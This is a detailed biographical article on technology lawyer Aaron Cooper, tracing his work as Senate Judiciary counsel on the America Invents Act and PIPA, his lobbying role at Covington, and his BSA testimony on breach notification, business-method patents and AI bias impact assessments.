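# Aaron Cooper: Career from Senate Judiciary Counsel to Head of Global Policy at the Business Software Alliance

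## Education, jobs and dates in the official record

Aaron Cooper is an American technology lawyer who leads the global policy team of the Business Software Alliance (BSA), the trade association of companies that sell software to other businesses. Earlier he was chief counsel for intellectual property and antitrust to Patrick Leahy, the Vermont Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee. Jenner & Block's *Aaron R. Cooper* profiles a different Washington lawyer, who also went to Princeton and works on AI and cybersecurity.

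Most public information about Cooper's career comes from his employers' short biographies and press releases. These give the same sequence of jobs but few dates. The dates for the start of his Senate years come from press and advocacy reports of his departure in 2013.

### Education and first jobs

Cooper earned his undergraduate degree from Princeton University and his law degree from Vanderbilt University. He then clerked for Judge Gerald Tjoflat of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Law clerks are usually recent graduates who spend a year or two researching the law and helping a judge draft opinions.

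BSA's current official biography, *Aaron Cooper*, gives no year for either of his degrees or for his clerkship. Kinney Recruiting's *Senate Judiciary Committee's Chief IP Counsel Joins Covington*, a recruiter's copy of a law firm's 2013 announcement, also omits these years, but it places the clerkship after law school and the start of Cooper's career at the firm, Covington & Burling, in 2001. Covington combines a legal practice with lobbying in Washington. Cooper joined as an associate, a salaried lawyer below the rank of partner. If he followed the usual path for an American lawyer, from law school to a clerkship and then to a firm, he had finished law school and the clerkship by 2001.

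### Senate staff, 2005 to 2013

Knowledge Ecology International (KEI) is a nonprofit that campaigns on intellectual property, often on behalf of consumers and patients. Its short post on Cooper's 2013 move, *Aaron Cooper, leaves Leahy's staff*, dates his start on Capitol Hill to 2005. His first job there was as legal counsel to Senator Paul Sarbanes, a Maryland Democrat. KEI also quoted a report by the news service IP-Watch that Cooper had been with the Judiciary Committee since 2006. This is consistent with a 2013 news story in The Hill, *Top Judiciary panel aide to lead new team at Covington & Burling*, which credited him with more than seven years on the committee. He therefore worked for Sarbanes for two years at most.

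According to KEI, Cooper took the committee's top intellectual property job in 2009. None of these accounts includes his title or duties there between 2006 and 2009. The later biographies list only the senior title, so BSA's page doesn't show that he had already spent about three years on the committee.

A chief counsel is the senior lawyer on a committee chair's staff for a given field. The chief counsel drafts bills, negotiates their wording with other offices and the affected industries, and plans how to get them passed, while the senator decides what to sponsor and how to vote. Covington & Burling (2013) described the post similarly when it rehired Cooper, and said he had held "primary responsibility" for all of Leahy's intellectual property and antitrust initiatives. Those included the America Invents Act, the 2011 overhaul of patent law. The Hill also listed the PROTECT IP Act, an anti-piracy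 bill that Congress dropped in 2012.

### The return to Covington

Covington announced on 12 November 2013 that it had hired Cooper and that he would start on 9 December. He had already left the committee by the time The Hill reported the move. He was to work with two former members of Congress the firm had hired that year, the Arizona Republican Jon Kyl and the California Democrat Howard Berman. Both had dealt with Cooper while serving on their chambers' Judiciary committees. In April the firm had also hired Richard Hertling, a former staff director of the House Judiciary Committee.

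The two accounts of the job differ slightly. The Hill reported that Cooper would lead a new team on intellectual property, while Covington said only that he would play a "pivotal role" in its public policy and government affairs practice.

BSA's biographies give his rank at Covington as "of counsel", a title for a senior lawyer who is neither a partner nor an associate. Covington & Burling's *Covington Announces Seven New Counsel* (2014) lists Cooper among four lawyers promoted to that rank effective 1 April 2014, almost four months after he joined the firm. It describes his practice as setting and pursuing policy objectives in intellectual property, antitrust and communications law.

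KEI criticized the move. Its headline quoted the words "help corporate clients on IP and antitrust issues" from the IP-Watch report, and KEI commented that Cooper was going back to his old firm "now as a rainmaker", lawyers' slang for someone valued for the business he brings in. KEI also noted that he had done much of the staff work on the PROTECT IP Act. It alleged no breach of any rule. Its implied objection is to the common movement of people between congressional staffs and lobbying firms, which lets companies buy knowledge and contacts gained in public service.

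Cooper told The Hill that he had enjoyed working for Leahy, "but it's time for me to return to the private sector." He also explained the move to Politico, in remarks that KEI reproduced, saying that many subjects in the news never make progress in Congress, whereas intellectual property issues "really do have that ability to gain traction." In the copy of the announcement that Kinney Recruiting posted, he spoke of building a niche in the field and helping clients "navigate and shape global policy developments."

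KEI and Covington largely agree on what the arrangement was but disagree about whether it is objectionable. Covington said that Cooper would help corporate clients with legislative initiatives in the fields he had just handled for the committee's chairman, and the remark to Politico implied that there was demand for such help. Whether "rainmaker" proved accurate is harder to judge, since neither KEI nor the firm named a client he brought in or a bill he worked on there. He stayed at the firm a little over two years.

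### Titles at BSA

In late January 2016, BSA announced that Cooper would join on 22 February as Vice President, Strategic Policy Initiatives, to lead the association's policy priorities and strategy (BSA, 2016). Victoria Espinel, BSA's chief executive since 2013, praised his "deep knowledge of the industry's policy issues". This is the only one of his BSA titles with an exact starting date.

Cooper's second title was Vice President, Global Policy. He held it by 14 February 2018, when he gave it at a hearing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018). *Aaron Cooper*, an undated biography on the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) site, lists both titles but doesn't date the change, which could have come at any point in those two years.

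Cooper's promotion to Senior Vice President can be dated much more precisely, to between early October 2023 and early February 2024. BSA still listed him as a vice president in *Virtual Event* (2021), a notice of his testimony on AI on 13 October 2021, and again when it posted remarks he had made to Bloomberg on 6 October 2023 (BSA, 2023). A Bloomberg Law article of 7 February 2024, which BSA excerpted in *Focus on Data Flow Legislation Should Be Strong Security, Privacy Requirements* (2024), identifies him as senior vice president. BSA used the new title itself three weeks later in *SVP Aaron Cooper Emphasizes Data Transfer Restrictions Could Have Wide-Ranging Impact* (2024).

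BSA's *Form 990* for the year that ended on 30 September 2024 conflicts with the earlier documents because it still lists Cooper as "VP Global Policy". Form 990 is the annual return that tax-exempt organisations file with the US tax authorities. Whoever prepared it most likely shortened the title or carried it over from the year before.

The promotion seems to have changed Cooper's rank more than his duties. *Aaron Cooper*, an undated entry on The Org, a site that collects company organisation charts, lists his old title of vice president with the same job description that BSA now publishes under his new title.

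There is little on record about why Cooper took the work. In *Privacy Corner*, a profile for the trade newsletter FTCWatch, Hughes (2025) attributed his choice to a "commitment to compromise". Cooper told Hughes that as a Senate aide he had often tried to negotiate between industry groups when "no one wanted to talk to each other".

### What BSA is and whom it represents

A trade association is an organisation that companies in one industry pay to represent them. Its staff meet officials, testify before legislatures, comment on draft rules and talk to the press, taking positions that the members can broadly accept. When Cooper speaks for BSA, he is speaking for its members, and his personal opinion may differ.

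BSA's members make enterprise software, the programs and cloud services that organisations use to run payrolls, store files, design products or manage customers. The association works in more than 20 markets in the United States, Europe and Asia. For over a decade it used the name "BSA | The Software Alliance", which appears on most documents from Cooper's first years there. BSA (2025) announced that it was returning to its original name, Business Software Alliance, a change its board had approved in late 2024. Espinel said that the older name helped to clarify the association's work. The announcement gives the founding year as 1998, which looks like a misprint, since the tax return gives 1988.

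The tax return also shows that BSA took in $29.3 million in the year to September 2024. Membership dues supplied $16.2 million, or 55 per cent, and settlements supplied $10.2 million, or about a third. The return does not itemise the settlements. BSA appears in the news most often for its views on data and AI, but it also pursues companies that use software without a licence, and the settlements presumably come from that work. It reported about 3,200 such enforcement actions during the year, and the removal of some 137,000 web pages that hosted infringing material.

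BSA's membership has changed a good deal during Cooper's time. A footnote to his 2018 House testimony lists 24 companies, including Adobe, Apple, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce and Symantec. BSA's *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime in SB 827* (2026), a letter to a Maryland Senate committee signed by Cooper's colleague Meghan Pensyl, lists 44, only 14 of which were members in 2018. Apple, Symantec, SAS and Splunk are among the companies no longer listed. Not all of them decided to leave, since Cisco, which is on the 2026 list, bought Splunk in 2024.

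The 30 newcomers include large business software companies such as SAP and ServiceNow, the accounting and consulting firm EY, and two companies whose main business is building AI models, OpenAI and Cohere. The 2018 list had no company whose main business was building AI models, although several members already sold AI products. Google, Amazon, Meta and Anthropic are not on the 2026 list. Most members build AI into products for business customers or use models made by others, so rules that divide responsibility between the developer of an AI system and the organisation that uses it affect them in both roles.

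### How the portfolio changed

BSA has revised its summary of Cooper's work as its priorities have changed. The 2016 announcement listed privacy, trade, intellectual property, encryption and the sharing of data across borders. The IAPP biography, from his earlier period as Vice President for Global Policy, lists only data privacy and security, intellectual property, and trade. Neither mentions AI. The 2018 testimony does, but only in a list of technologies that BSA's members were developing, alongside cloud computing and blockchain.

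In October 2021 Cooper testified for BSA at a hearing on AI. His current biography has a new list of issues: data privacy, cybersecurity, AI regulation, data flows and digital trade. If The Org copied its entry accurately, BSA adopted this wording before his promotion, so by the first weeks of 2024 at the latest. Privacy and trade remain from the first version, but encryption and intellectual property, the field in which Cooper made his name, are no longer separate items.

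BSA has also changed its description of Cooper's earlier jobs. In the IAPP version, he was "Chief Counsel for Intellectual Property and Antitrust Law" in the Senate and advised on intellectual property, communications and privacy at Covington. In the current version, he was "a Chief Counsel" and his Covington work covered "a broad range of technology issues". Both versions are accurate, but the current one makes him look like a technology generalist and leaves out that he spent most of his Senate career on patents, copyright and competition law.

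BSA's biography of Cooper does not mention intellectual property, but neither he nor the association has left the field. The association's tax return still lists intellectual property rights among its policy subjects, though AI now comes first. BSA repeats the biography on Cooper's author page on its blog, where the top two posts listed are both about patents.

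## Legislation drafted for Senator Leahy

The largest bill Cooper handled in the Senate, the America Invents Act (AIA) of 2011, also dealt with patents. The Hill described him as the lead staffer on the bill, and he told the newspaper that its passage was his proudest moment. According to Covington & Burling, he drafted and negotiated the bill and developed the strategy for passing it.

Leahy thanked Cooper on the Senate floor after the first Senate vote on the bill and again before the last. In the Congressional Record (2011) for 8 March, he praised the "countless hours" Cooper had spent in meetings with members, staff and interested parties. On 8 September, with Cooper sitting beside him, he said Cooper had given the bill "more hours than I even want to think about", according to the Congressional Record's *Leahy-Smith America Invents Act* (2011).

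Both times Leahy credited Cooper with helping to preserve the bill's reforms, and the bill's history suggests that he chose the word "preserve" carefully. Representatives Lamar Smith and Howard Berman had introduced the first version in the House six years earlier, and Susan Davies was Leahy's chief intellectual property counsel while the bill was taking shape. Cooper took that job in 2009, so he seems to have inherited the main ideas and had to keep them in a bill that could pass.

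### What the America Invents Act changed

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) first checks that the invention is useful, new and not obvious to someone skilled in the field. Examiners sometimes miss earlier work, known as prior art, and grant patents they should have refused.

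The Congressional Research Service's *The Leahy-Smith America Invents Act* describes the complaints behind the law. Poor patents and expensive lawsuits encouraged speculators, often called patent trolls, to buy patents and enforce them against other companies. A company might settle with a troll because that cost less than proving in court that the patent was invalid. The United States was also the only country that still awarded patents to the first person to invent something, which could make it harder for American inventors to obtain rights abroad.

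The AIA replaced that rule with "first-inventor-to-file" for applications from 16 March 2013. Suppose one chemist makes a new compound on 1 August and applies for a patent on 1 November, while another independently makes it on 1 September and applies on 1 October. The first chemist would get the patent under the old rule, but the second would get it under the new one.

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, objected that large corporations would use their resources to file before small inventors. The law does not let anyone patent a copied invention, and the USPTO can hold proceedings to decide whether an applicant took the idea from someone else. Inventors who publish their work also have a year to apply without losing their rights. These protections do not help an inventor who keeps the work private and files after a company that developed the same invention independently.

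Leahy accepted a further House change, to the defence for companies that use an invention in secret before someone else patents it. The defence had covered only business methods, and the Senate's version had widened it only slightly. The final law extended it to every kind of technology.

The AIA also created new ways to challenge a patent at the USPTO. Within nine months of the grant, a challenger can request a post-grant review and raise any legal defect that would make the invention unpatentable. After that, a challenger can request inter partes review (IPR) for the rest of the patent's life, but can argue only that the invention was not new or was obvious, based on earlier patents or printed publications.

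The covered business method (CBM) program was narrower and lasted eight years. It applied to patents on data processing for financial products and services, excluded "technological inventions", and was open only to those a patent owner had sued or accused of infringement. Leahy told the Senate that "financial" included insurers, brokerages and mutual funds as well as banks. He said the program should not reach technologies common to all businesses, such as business software. Cooper discussed the program in his 2018 testimony for BSA.

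Two years after the AIA became law, Peter Pappas, a former USPTO chief of staff who was consulting for Google, called for a wider program in Roll Call's *Patent Reform's Unfinished Business*. He wrote that the office had agreed to review 18 of the 23 challenged patents, and that it did so only if at least one of a patent's claims was probably invalid, which he considered a high bar. The figures don't settle the matter, since the first challengers may well have picked the weakest patents.

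### How a patent challenge works

IPR replaced an older procedure in which the USPTO re-examined a patent with no fixed deadline. For example, a software company sued by a patent owner can petition the office to cancel the patent if it finds an article that described the same invention before the owner applied for the patent. Morgan Lewis' *Inter Partes Review (IPR)* (2021), a law firm's guide, explains that anyone except the patent owner can file a petition, but a company facing a lawsuit loses the right one year after receiving the complaint, or if it has already gone to court to challenge the patent.

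The owner may file a preliminary response. The office then has up to three months to decide whether to open a trial, according to the law firm Finnegan, and it must take up all of the petition's arguments or none of them. To get a trial, the company must show a "reasonable likelihood" of defeating at least one of the patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what the owner controls.

The trial takes place before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the USPTO. The two sides gather evidence, file further arguments and can ask for a hearing, as USPTO's *What is PTAB?* explains. The owner gets one chance to amend the patent, or more for good cause. The board must rule within a year of opening the trial, or 18 months with good reason, and the loser can ask the board to reconsider or can appeal to a federal court. If the patent survives, the company can't later use any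 argument that it raised or reasonably could have raised, so a petition is risky for a company that still has a lawsuit to defend.

The office can also turn down a petition for reasons unrelated to the quality of the patent. In March 2025 the USPTO began taking separate briefs on this question. The owner's brief was due within two months of the notice accepting the petition for filing, and the challenger's was due a month later. According to an explainer on the legal news site Mondaq, the USPTO's director considered these briefs before a panel of the board looked at the merits. If the owner filed no brief, the case went straight to the panel. Access to IPR therefore depends on the office's policy as well as the statute. Cooper was still writing about the procedure in 2026.

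### The votes on the AIA

The Senate passed its version 95 to 5 in March 2011, after 87 senators voted to keep the first-inventor-to-file provision. The House Judiciary Committee approved a companion bill 32 to 3 in April, according to the law firm Banner Witcoff. The Senate accepted the House's text 89 to 9 on 8 September, and President Obama signed it eight days later.

In March the Senate had voted to guarantee that the USPTO could keep all the fees it collected, which Congress had often spent elsewhere. The House weakened the guarantee, and on the last day Senator Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, proposed to restore it. Leahy had long opposed the diversion of fees, but he argued that the House would not take the bill up again. The Senate set Coburn's amendment aside by 50 to 48, a closer margin than in the final vote on the bill.

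Leahy gave the same reason for opposing an amendment by Senator Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican. Sessions wanted to remove a House provision that he called a bailout for a drug company and its law firm, which had missed a patent deadline. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, the committee's senior Republican, replied that the provision only set a uniform way of counting the days. The provision stayed in, and John McCain voted against the bill because of it. If Covington's description of his role is right, Cooper helped plan the strategy of accepting the House's text, although the decision was Leahy's.

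### The PROTECT IP Act

KEI credited Cooper with much of the staff work on the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), Leahy's attempt to stop foreign websites from selling counterfeit goods and pirated films, music and software to Americans. Federal agents were already seizing the web addresses of pirate sites, 112 of them between June 2010 and February 2011, but they could seize only addresses registered in the United States. In *A Legal Analysis of S. 968, the PROTECT IP Act*, Brian Yeh (2011), a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, presented the bill as a way of acting through American companies that the foreign sites relied on, and explained the objections to it.

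The Justice Department could ask a court for an order against a foreign site "dedicated to infringing activities", meaning one with no other significant use or one designed, run or marketed mainly for piracy. With the court's order, it could then require four kinds of company to act:

- internet providers and others that look up web addresses had to stop directing users to the site;
- search engines had to remove their links to it;
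- payment companies had to stop processing its American sales;
- advertising networks had to stop doing business with it.

Copyright and trademark owners could also bring suits against American and foreign web addresses, but they could use the resulting court orders only against payment companies and advertising networks.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved PIPA by voice vote on 26 May 2011, two weeks after Leahy introduced it. The committee had approved a predecessor by 19 to 0 in November 2010. Its report on PIPA, *Preventing Real Online Threats to Economic Creativity and Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011), lists well over a hundred supporters, including film studios, trade unions, Microsoft and the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which later hired Cooper. Victoria Espinel, who now runs BSA, testified at two of the committee's related hearings as the White House's coordinator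 for intellectual property enforcement. Google declined an invitation to testify at another.

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, put a hold on the bill, meaning he would object to bringing it to the floor without a formal vote. Outside Congress, critics argued that the definition of a pirate site was broad enough to catch lawful speech. Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, compared blocking web addresses to Chinese censorship. American Express and other companies feared that copyright owners would file lawsuits against foreign sites in bulk and send the resulting court orders to payment firms. Supporters replied that courts had long used injunctions against copyright infringement, and that the limits on private orders would prevent a flood of cases.

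The most specific criticism came from five internet engineers. In *Security and Other Technical Concerns Raised by the DNS Filtering Requirements*, Crocker, Dagon and colleagues (2011) supported the bill's goals and its measures to cut off payments and advertising for pirate sites, but objected to its use of the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name such as senate.gov into the numerical address of a computer. A newer security standard, DNSSEC, adds a digital signature to each answer so that software can reject forgeries. The bill would have had DNS servers redirect users from a pirate site to a government notice, which software using DNSSEC would reject as a forgery. If the servers gave no answer instead, the software could not tell whether the cause was a court order or an attack.

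The engineers also expected the blocking to fail. Users could switch to a foreign DNS server, and pirate sites could make the change for them, which would expose users to fraud. After the government seized rojadirecta.com, traffic to rojadirecta.es soon reached a similar level. The Senate Judiciary Committee conceded that users could get around a block, but argued that many visitors to these sites were not looking for illegal goods and would go elsewhere. That argument is reasonable on effectiveness but doesn't address the security problem, on which the bill only ordered the Commerce Department to report on whether DNSSEC could still be deployed.

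On 18 January 2012, Wikipedia and other websites went dark in protest, and more than seven million people joined a Google petition. The Washington Times (2012) reported that several co-sponsors withdrew their support. Two days after the blackout, Senate Majority Leader Harry Reid postponed a test vote, and Smith put off work on the House's similar bill (MPR News, *Senate leader Reid postpones vote on anti-piracy bill*, 2012). Neither bill recovered. IP-Watch (2012) quoted Leahy calling the retreat "a knee-jerk reaction to a monumental problem". Senator Ron Wyden welcomed the postponement, though he agreed that piracy needed action and was already promoting an alternative bill, according to his office's *Wyden and Moran Respond to the Postponing of Protect IP Vote* (2012).

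Cooper told The Hill in 2013 that he had helped bring the bill through committee and that the protest had stopped it before a floor vote. He said that industries respond differently to legislation they see as "harmful to their interests". This explanation fits Google and the payment companies, which would have had to carry out the orders, better than it fits the engineers, who wanted the bill to succeed without DNS blocking.

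Cooper also said that Leahy had taught him to address as many concerns as possible while keeping the overall objective. The committee had addressed concerns about speech by narrowing the predecessor bill's definition of a pirate site, but the bill it approved still included DNS blocking. Cooper's remarks to The Hill were brief, and he may have had more to say about the engineers than it printed.

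### Two smaller laws

Covington & Burling also described Cooper as Leahy's lead counsel on two narrower laws. The Satellite Television Extension and Localism Act of 2010 renewed through 2014 a copyright licence that lets satellite companies carry distant network stations to homes that can't receive a local one by antenna. It also updated the rules for digital broadcasting.

The Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act of 2012 extended the offence of trade secret theft to secrets about products and services that a company uses in interstate commerce. Congress passed it after a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a former Goldman Sachs programmer who had copied the bank's trading software. The court found that the existing law did not cover the software because the bank used it internally and did not intend to sell it.

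### How far the credit goes

Congressional aides' names rarely appear on the bills and reports they help write. PIPA's committee report was issued under Leahy's name, and the AIA is named after Leahy and Smith. Credit for staff work therefore comes mostly from employers, colleagues and the aides themselves, who all have reasons to overstate an aide's role.

Covington was introducing a new hire to clients, and its announcement named three laws that passed but left out PIPA. A later biography in The National Law Review repeats the firm's wording about the AIA almost exactly, so it isn't independent support. Kyl and Berman, who praised Cooper's ability "to get things done", were about to work with him. KEI had a motive to criticize Cooper, since it disapproved of his move to the firm, but it still credited him with helping to develop and pass the AIA.

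Leahy's thanks carry more weight because he gave them at the time and had supervised the work, although senators customarily praise their staff when a bill passes. In September 2011 he named 15 current and former aides from both chambers. He put Cooper first and said the most about him, which supports The Hill's description of him as the lead staffer. In *Episode 8* (2019) of a podcast from the patent news site IPWatchdog, Cooper looked back on the AIA's passage and the review procedures it created. Leahy, Covington, The Hill and KEI did not identify any provision Cooper wrote or compromise he proposed, so his influence on the content of these laws is much harder to judge than his part in passing them.

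## Testimony to Congress for the software industry

Cooper testified before House panels twice in early 2018, on data breaches and on patents, and again in October 2021, on AI, each time presenting BSA's positions. Witnesses at these hearings file a written statement, summarise it in about five minutes and then take questions.

### A federal law on data breaches

In 2017 hackers stole personal data on about 145 million Americans from Equifax, a company that compiles credit reports. On 14 February 2018 a House Financial Services subcommittee considered whether Congress should set national rules for protecting personal data and notifying people of breaches. Nathan Taylor, a lawyer who advises companies on breaches, testified that 48 states required companies to notify people of a breach, but only 15 had general laws requiring companies to secure personal data (House Financial Services Committee,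 *Examining the Current Data Security and Breach Notification Regulatory Regime*, 2018).

Cooper wanted one national standard for both. Cooper (2018), in *Testimony of Aaron Cooper*, said the standard should reduce the risk of breaches, limit the harm from those that still happen, and make compliance simpler.

For the first goal, he proposed requiring every company that holds sensitive personal information to take reasonable security measures, in proportion to its business and the data it holds. He opposed laws that mandate particular products or methods, because companies need to change their defences as threats change. Kim Sponem, who ran a Wisconsin credit union, supported him on flexibility. She said that if her credit union still followed its standards from five years earlier, "we would have been hacked by now."

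Companies may not know whether they comply with a flexible rule. Paul Rosenzweig of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, already relied on a vague standard of reasonable behaviour, which companies had to work out from its settlements. Cooper suggested that Congress consider presuming that a company complies if it follows recognised industry standards.

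On the second goal, Cooper said companies should notify people when a breach exposes them to identity theft or fraud, but need not when the thieves get only encrypted data they can't read. He opposed a fixed deadline because the first information about a breach is often wrong. He told the subcommittee it was "more important that the information be accurate than that it be fast". The FTC and state attorneys general would penalise unreasonable delay.

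He also wanted the notice to come from the company the customer had dealt with. This makes sense when a diner's card number leaks, because the diner knows the restaurant but has probably never heard of its payment processor. It also suits BSA's members, which mostly handle data for other businesses and would seldom have to notify the public themselves. Representative Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat, complained that some technology vendors opposed a duty to report breaches they discovered.

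The third goal required preemption, meaning that a federal law would replace the state laws. Cooper counted 52 notification standards, from 48 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. They differed on what counts as personal information, what triggers a notice, what it must contain, and who must receive it and when. An online shop with customers across the country would have to work through all of them while still trying to find out what the thieves took. Cooper argued that this work diverted companies from repairing the damage.

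Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, disagreed about preemption. He too wanted a federal standard, but as a minimum that states could exceed. He said that California had first covered financial data and then added medical records as new kinds of breach appeared, and that a national law that stopped states from doing this would leave more people exposed to identity theft. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, feared that a compromise among members from so many states would produce a weak rule.

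Rotenberg also thought 72 hours was probably a good target for notification, the same limit the European Union was about to introduce. He opposed any test of harm like Cooper's, because the company that lost the data would often decide whether its customers were at risk. He preferred that companies report every breach and let customers judge the risk for themselves.

Rosenzweig called a federal minimum the worst of both worlds because companies would face a new federal law on top of all the state ones. That is a fair objection about compliance costs, but only Cooper's third goal depends on removing state laws. A federal minimum would have extended security rules to the 35 states without general ones and left stronger state laws in place. The case for removing state laws therefore depends largely on how much their differences slow a company's response to a breach. Cooper cited many figures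 on the cost of breaches but none on that delay.

His three goals also did not address who should pay for breaches. Sponem said breaches, mostly at merchants and other companies, cost her credit union more than $1 million in 2017, up from about $350,000 in 2013. She wanted negligent companies to bear those losses.

The subcommittee held another hearing in March 2018 on a draft bill by its chairman, Blaine Luetkemeyer, according to the website of CDIA, the credit bureaus' trade association. Congress did not pass the bill. Alabama and South Dakota, the last two states without notification laws, adopted them that spring.

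By June 2026 Congress had still not passed a national breach law. That month a House panel debated the SECURE Data Act, a broader Republican bill on consumer privacy, and Kate Goodloe rather than Cooper testified for BSA. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) quoted Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the full committee, as saying the bill would invalidate state laws on breach notification. Lawyers have read the bill differently. Paul, Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act* warned that it might displace state-law claims over breaches, while Alston & Bird's *One Federal Privacy Bill to Rule Them All*, which appears to discuss the same bill, concluded that state notification laws would still apply.

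The argument over preemption had changed little in eight years. EPIC's *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* objected that the bill would set a maximum national standard weaker than the weakest state law.

### Ending the business method patent program

On 20 March 2018, Cooper testified about the covered business method (CBM) program, the America Invents Act's temporary procedure for challenging financial patents at the patent office. The program was due to end in September 2020, and a House Judiciary subcommittee was considering whether to extend it. Cooper asked Congress to let it expire.

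Cooper's first reason, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Transitional Program for Covered Business Method Patents* (2018), was that the program addressed a temporary problem. After a 1998 federal appeals court decision, the patent office began issuing patents on ways of doing business in finance. The Supreme Court effectively reversed that practice in 2010, and Congress allowed eight years to clear out the bad patents issued in between. Cooper said the job was nearly done, since challenges had fallen from 177 in 2014 to 48 in 2017. The patent office also recommended ending the program on schedule.

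Cooper's second reason was that the program singled out one area of technology. He argued that an extra way to challenge software-related patents lowers their value, even when the patents are valid. He said challengers had also used the program against patents on cybersecurity and database design, which Congress had not intended. On this point, he was defending a limit that Leahy had described in 2011.

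BSA's members own many patents and are also frequent targets of infringement claims. Cooper therefore supported inter partes review (IPR), which covers every field.

David Hale, a lawyer for the online stockbroker TD Ameritrade, wanted Congress to make the CBM program permanent. He gave a different explanation for the fall in challenges. Owners of weak patents, he said, had stopped suing because they expected to lose a review. They could wait for the program to end and then claim damages for infringements up to six years old. Hale said that if he held a patent from 2005, "I would wait." He added that the office had issued more than 85,000 business method patents and was issuing thousands more each year.

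Hale also considered IPR a poor substitute because it allows fewer grounds for a challenge. A CBM review could also cancel a patent because its wording was too vague or its subject was not patentable, such as an abstract method of hedging against price changes. He said the average CBM review affected almost 18 companies facing lawsuits, compared with about seven for an IPR.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had just finished a study of the program. John Neumann, who presented it, said companies had filed 524 petitions against 359 patents in five years, and the patent office's board had invalidated about a third of those patents. The board had met all its deadlines. Most of the people GAO interviewed wanted to keep the program or parts of it, and they generally agreed that it had reduced litigation.

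GAO took no position on extending the program, and Neumann said it had left that decision to policymakers. Cooper pointed out that GAO's only recommendation was not about an extension, but this was therefore weak support for his case. The interviews gave some support to Hale, because people told GAO that the program had deterred owners from asserting weaker patents. Cooper called the sample small and said, without giving a count, that the "vast majority" of patent holders and users opposed the program. Neumann replied that GAO had consulted a broad range of interests, including software companies.

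Darrell Issa, the California Republican who chaired the hearing, called Cooper "the lone dissenter" on the panel and suggested that the patent office had kept issuing bad business method patents after 2010. Cooper conceded that the office often issued bad patents in every field, but said IPR and post-grant review could deal with them. This weakened the argument that the problem was confined to a period that had ended. When Issa asked what he would change if Congress extended the program, Cooper agreed that it should apply equally to all patents. BSA seems to have objected more to the unequal treatment of software than to the wider grounds for challenging a patent.

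Congress did not extend the program, which ended on schedule in September 2020. Letting it expire was the only one of Cooper's three main requests that required no action from Congress, so the outcome is weak evidence that his testimony changed anyone's mind.

### A framework for finding bias in AI

On 13 October 2021, Cooper testified before the House Financial Services Committee's task force on AI, which was examining how ethical frameworks could encourage responsible use of the technology. He presented *Confronting Bias*, a guide BSA had published in June, and attached it to his statement. The guide covers AI systems that produce unjustifiably worse results for people of a particular race, sex, age or other group.

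Cooper illustrated the problem with an algorithm that hospitals used to identify patients who needed urgent care. Its designers used past health care spending as a stand-in for medical need. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees doctors easily and had bills of $10,000 last year, while the other has poor access to care and had bills of $5,000. A system that measures need by spending will put the first patient ahead. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally sick white patients.

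The mistake was choosing to predict spending. The algorithm could have forecast spending accurately for every group and still have ranked patients unfairly. Removing race from the data would not have solved the problem, because the spending figures already reflected unequal access. The checks in BSA's guide therefore start before anyone collects data.

### How the impact assessment works

An impact assessment is a documented review of the harm a system could cause, how serious that harm would be and what the company has done to reduce it. BSA recommended more thorough assessments for riskier systems. Software that identifies fonts may not need a full assessment, but a system that helps decide who gets credit or housing does. A bank building a system to assess loan applications would work through three phases.

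In the design phase, the team writes down the system's purpose, its users, its likely misuses and exactly what it predicts, such as whether a borrower will miss payments. The team also lists the people the system could harm, chooses a measure of fairness and explains why it chose that one. Fairness measures can conflict, so the choice matters. For example, a bank could apply the same risk limit to every applicant or approve the same share of applicants from each group, but it usually can't do both if the groups' estimated risks differ.

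The team then records where the training data came from, who labelled it and what is missing, and compares the data with the population that will apply for loans. If loan officers once rejected good applicants from one group, a system trained on their decisions could repeat that pattern. The team must document any attempt to correct the data and explain why it accepted any remaining risk. For a high-risk system, senior managers see the assessment and decide whether the project goes ahead.

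During development, the team explains why it chose its inputs and checks whether any of them stand in for race, sex or another sensitive trait. In BSA's example, whether an applicant has a Mac or a PC may help predict repayment, but Mac ownership is closely correlated with race. Income is correlated with gender, but a bank can justify using it because it directly affects the ability to repay. Shoe size is also correlated with gender but has no such justification. The team then compares error rates across groups and records any changes it makes to the model. Employees who did not help build the system review the results.

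For deployment, the company names the people responsible for the system's decisions and plans how they will detect and respond to failures and, if necessary, switch the system off safely. It also decides how to monitor for "drift", the loss of accuracy when new applicants or economic conditions differ from the training data. The records should include a schedule for auditing the assessment and a plan for retiring the system. BSA also recommended giving people a way to appeal against consequential decisions.

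The developer that builds the system and the deployer that uses it may be different companies. BSA divided the work between them according to how they train the model:

- if every customer gets the same fixed model, the developer does most of the work;
- if customers can adapt or retrain the model with their own data, both share it;
- if the developer builds a model to order from one customer's data, both have duties but the customer has more.

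In every case, the developer should give customers enough information to make their own assessments. Cooper noted that some customers, for privacy or other reasons, don't let the developer see the data they use to retrain a model. The developer can't check that data for bias, which is a good reason to share the work with customers. Sharing it also limits the duties of BSA members that sell adaptable AI tools.

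### A legal duty, but no outside check

BSA's guide is voluntary, but Cooper ended his statement by urging Congress to require impact assessments before organisations deploy high-risk AI. He also said that an otherwise unlawful decision should not escape liability just because AI was involved. As with data security, he wanted the law to require a process and leave companies to choose their methods.

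In February 2022, Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The bill, which Congress did not pass, would have required large companies to assess automated systems used in important decisions and send summaries of the assessments to the FTC. Cooper continued to call for AI legislation in articles and press statements.

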